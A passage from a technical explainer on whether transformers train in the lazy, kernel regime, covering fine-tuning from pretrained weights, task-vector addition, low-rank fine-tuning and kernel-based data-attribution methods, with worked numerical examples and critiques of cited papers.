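The distance unexpectedly grows with width for the attention network, but this network is closer to its kernel than the control is to its own in five of the six comparisons. Both networks used Adam, whose steps do not follow the fixed-kernel equation for gradient flow, so the distances do not isolate changes in the kernel. When Minoza and colleagues compared the finite and infinite kernels directly, ignoring their overall size, the gap shrank with width for both networks.

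Their theorem also concerns the kernel's distance from its infinite-width limit, whereas lazy training only requires the kernel to stay near its own starting value. In the two-factor model at width 100, the initial kernel typically differs from its limit of 2 by about 0.2, but it changes by only 0.01 when the output rises from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues likewise found that a network's own initial kernel predicted its training better than the infinite-width kernel did.

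This model has little in common with attention in a transformer. Since XXᵀX = X(XᵀX), the layer multiplies each example by the fixed matrix XᵀX. It has no trainable parameters, and it mixes different training examples, whereas a transformer's attention mixes tokens within one input. After this layer, the model is an ordinary two-layer network, which becomes linear as its width grows. Minoza and colleagues extend the bound to random query, key and value matrices, but only for the starting weights. They also tried a true softmax over the training set, but it gave nearly equal weight to every example and so mapped all the inputs to almost the same vector.

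The cubed condition number could still matter late in training, because a layer that spreads the eigenvalues this widely can make the slowest directions practically impossible to learn. This slows training without making the network nonlinear in its weights.

### Fine-tuning from pretrained weights

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on a smaller data set. The relevant linearization for fine-tuning is therefore at the pretrained weights, θ_PT, not at random weights. Pretraining produced the features of this linearization, ∇f(x; θ_PT), so fine-tuning can be nearly linear even if pretraining was far from lazy.

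The linearization is more accurate when the new task requires a smaller change in the model's outputs. In the earlier example f(θ) = e^θ, the linearization at an output of 20 is accurate enough to reach a target of 22, but not one of 40. Fine-tuning also typically lasts only two to five epochs, which limits how far the weights move.

Malladi and colleagues applied the tangent kernel to language-model fine-tuning in 2023. Their theory assumes that the pretraining task is closely related to the new one, so that the gradient of the new task at the pretrained weights goes to zero as the width grows. Sun and Raskutti dropped this assumption in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (2026). They proved that a fine-tuned transformer of width m differs from its linearization at the pretrained weights by at most order 1/√m, up to logarithmic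 factors, and that its kernel stays nearly constant.

Their proof achieves this by making pretraining lazy as well. It shows that pretraining moves the weights at most a distance of order 1/√m from their random initial values. In their scaling, that is the usual distance for lazy training, so the kernel is nearly the same at the pretrained weights as at the random ones. The theorem therefore does not cover models whose features changed during pretraining, which are the interesting case for fine-tuning. The network also divides the attention scores by N and draws the queries and keys independently, so in the infinite-size limit attention gives every token equal weight.

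Sun and Raskutti computed the kernel of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a language model with 16 heads per layer, on 100 examples from each of six tasks, and measured how fast the eigenvalues fall. If the k-th eigenvalue falls like k^(−2β), the theory predicts that the error after early stopping shrinks like n^(−2β/(2β+1)) with the number of examples n. A task with a larger β needs less data.

| Task | Measured β | Predicted fall in error from ten times the data |
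|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | 0.62 | 72% |
| Relatedness of sentences (SemRel) | 0.60 | 72% |
| Similarity of sentences (STS-12) | 0.58 | 71% |
| Paraphrase detection (MRPC) | 0.55 | 70% |
| Similarity of sentences (STS-B) | 0.54 | 70% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 0.51 | 69% |

Among the three classification tasks, the model learned the review task fastest, reaching nearly its best accuracy with fewer than 500 examples, and RTE slowest. The three regression tasks also followed the predicted order. But the predicted rates are almost identical, so they can't explain large differences between tasks, and some tasks may be harder. The experiments also don't show that fine-tuning is linear. Testing that would require training the linearized model on the same examples and comparing its outputs with the real model's.

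Adding task vectors tests linearity more directly. A task vector is the change in weights from fine-tuning on a task. If the model is linear near θ_PT, adding two task vectors to the pretrained weights adds the two changes in the output. Curvature adds a cross term. For example, if f = uv at (1, 1), raising either u or v by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, but raising both by 0.1 raises it by 0.21. Sun and Raskutti added the task vectors of pairs of fine-tuned GPT-Neo models, and the combined models performed well on both tasks, even when the two task vectors were correlated. This is encouraging, but a model can classify well even if its outputs differ from the linear prediction.

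Low-rank fine-tuning adds curvature. It freezes each pretrained matrix W and trains a correction BA, where B is tall and narrow and starts at zero, and A is short and wide and starts at random values. Even if the model were exactly linear in W, it would be quadratic in A and B together. In the two-factor model with u starting at zero, and with the rank of the correction in place of the width, the kernel grows by 22% at rank 8 and by 0.2% at rank 1,000 as the output goes from 0 to 1. Small ranks therefore reduce the number of trained parameters but make the model less linear in them, unless the output has to change only a little.

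Linear probing freezes the whole pretrained network and trains only a new output layer, so the model is exactly linear in the weights that change.

### Tracing predictions to training data

Data-attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Developers use them to find mislabelled or poisoned data. Retraining without an example would show how the prediction changes, but doing this for every example takes far too much computation. With a fixed kernel, the kernel regression formula gives this change without retraining.

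Three such methods, TRAK, DataInf and EK-FAC, use gradients at the trained weights, so they rely on the network or its loss having a simple form near those weights, as in claims B and C, and not on claim A. Minoza and colleagues argue that these methods lose their justification for transformers because they assume the model stays near the kernel regime throughout training, but the methods don't need an assumption that strong.

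A model with one weight, θ, shows the difference between linearizing at initialization and linearizing at the trained weights. Suppose θ starts at 0, and the model's output is e^θ on the training input and θ on a new input. Two training examples share the training input and have targets of 20 and 10, so the best fit is 15, at θ = 2.71. Removing the example with target 10 and retraining moves the fit to 20 and raises the output on the new input by 0.288. The linearization at the trained weights predicts a rise of 0.333, which is 16% too large, while the linearization at initialization predicts a rise of 5.

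So attribution can work reasonably well even in a network whose training was far from lazy, as long as removing the examples moves the solution only a short distance. It fails if retraining would lead to a different solution, because a linearization at one solution contains no information about the path to another. This could happen when the final kernel depends chaotically on the step size, as in the catapult runs. The effect of removing a large group of examples is also harder to predict than the effect of removing one.

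Minoza and colleagues tested how stable the scores are by altering each image by at most 0.03 per pixel and measuring what share of the most influential training examples changed from helpful to harmful. On ten-class MNIST, the share was 28.9% for the network with linearized attention and 3.3% for the one without. On ten-class CIFAR-10, the shares were 19.1% and 3.1%.

On CIFAR-10 images of only cars and planes, the gap disappeared, with a rate of 14.0% for the network with attention and 15.5% for the ReLU network without it. The proposed explanation is that a lower condition number makes attention less sensitive. But most of the change came from the ReLU network, whose rate rose from 3.1% to 15.5%, and a condition number that matters only for attention does not explain that rise.

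These flip rates do not measure whether the scores are accurate. A method can be stable but inaccurate, and even an accurate method can have a high flip rate, because changing the training images may change each image's true influence. Every score in these experiments came from the kernel formula, and none was checked by retraining. A direct check would retrain the model several times without chosen groups of examples and compare the resulting changes in its predictions with those calculated from the scores.
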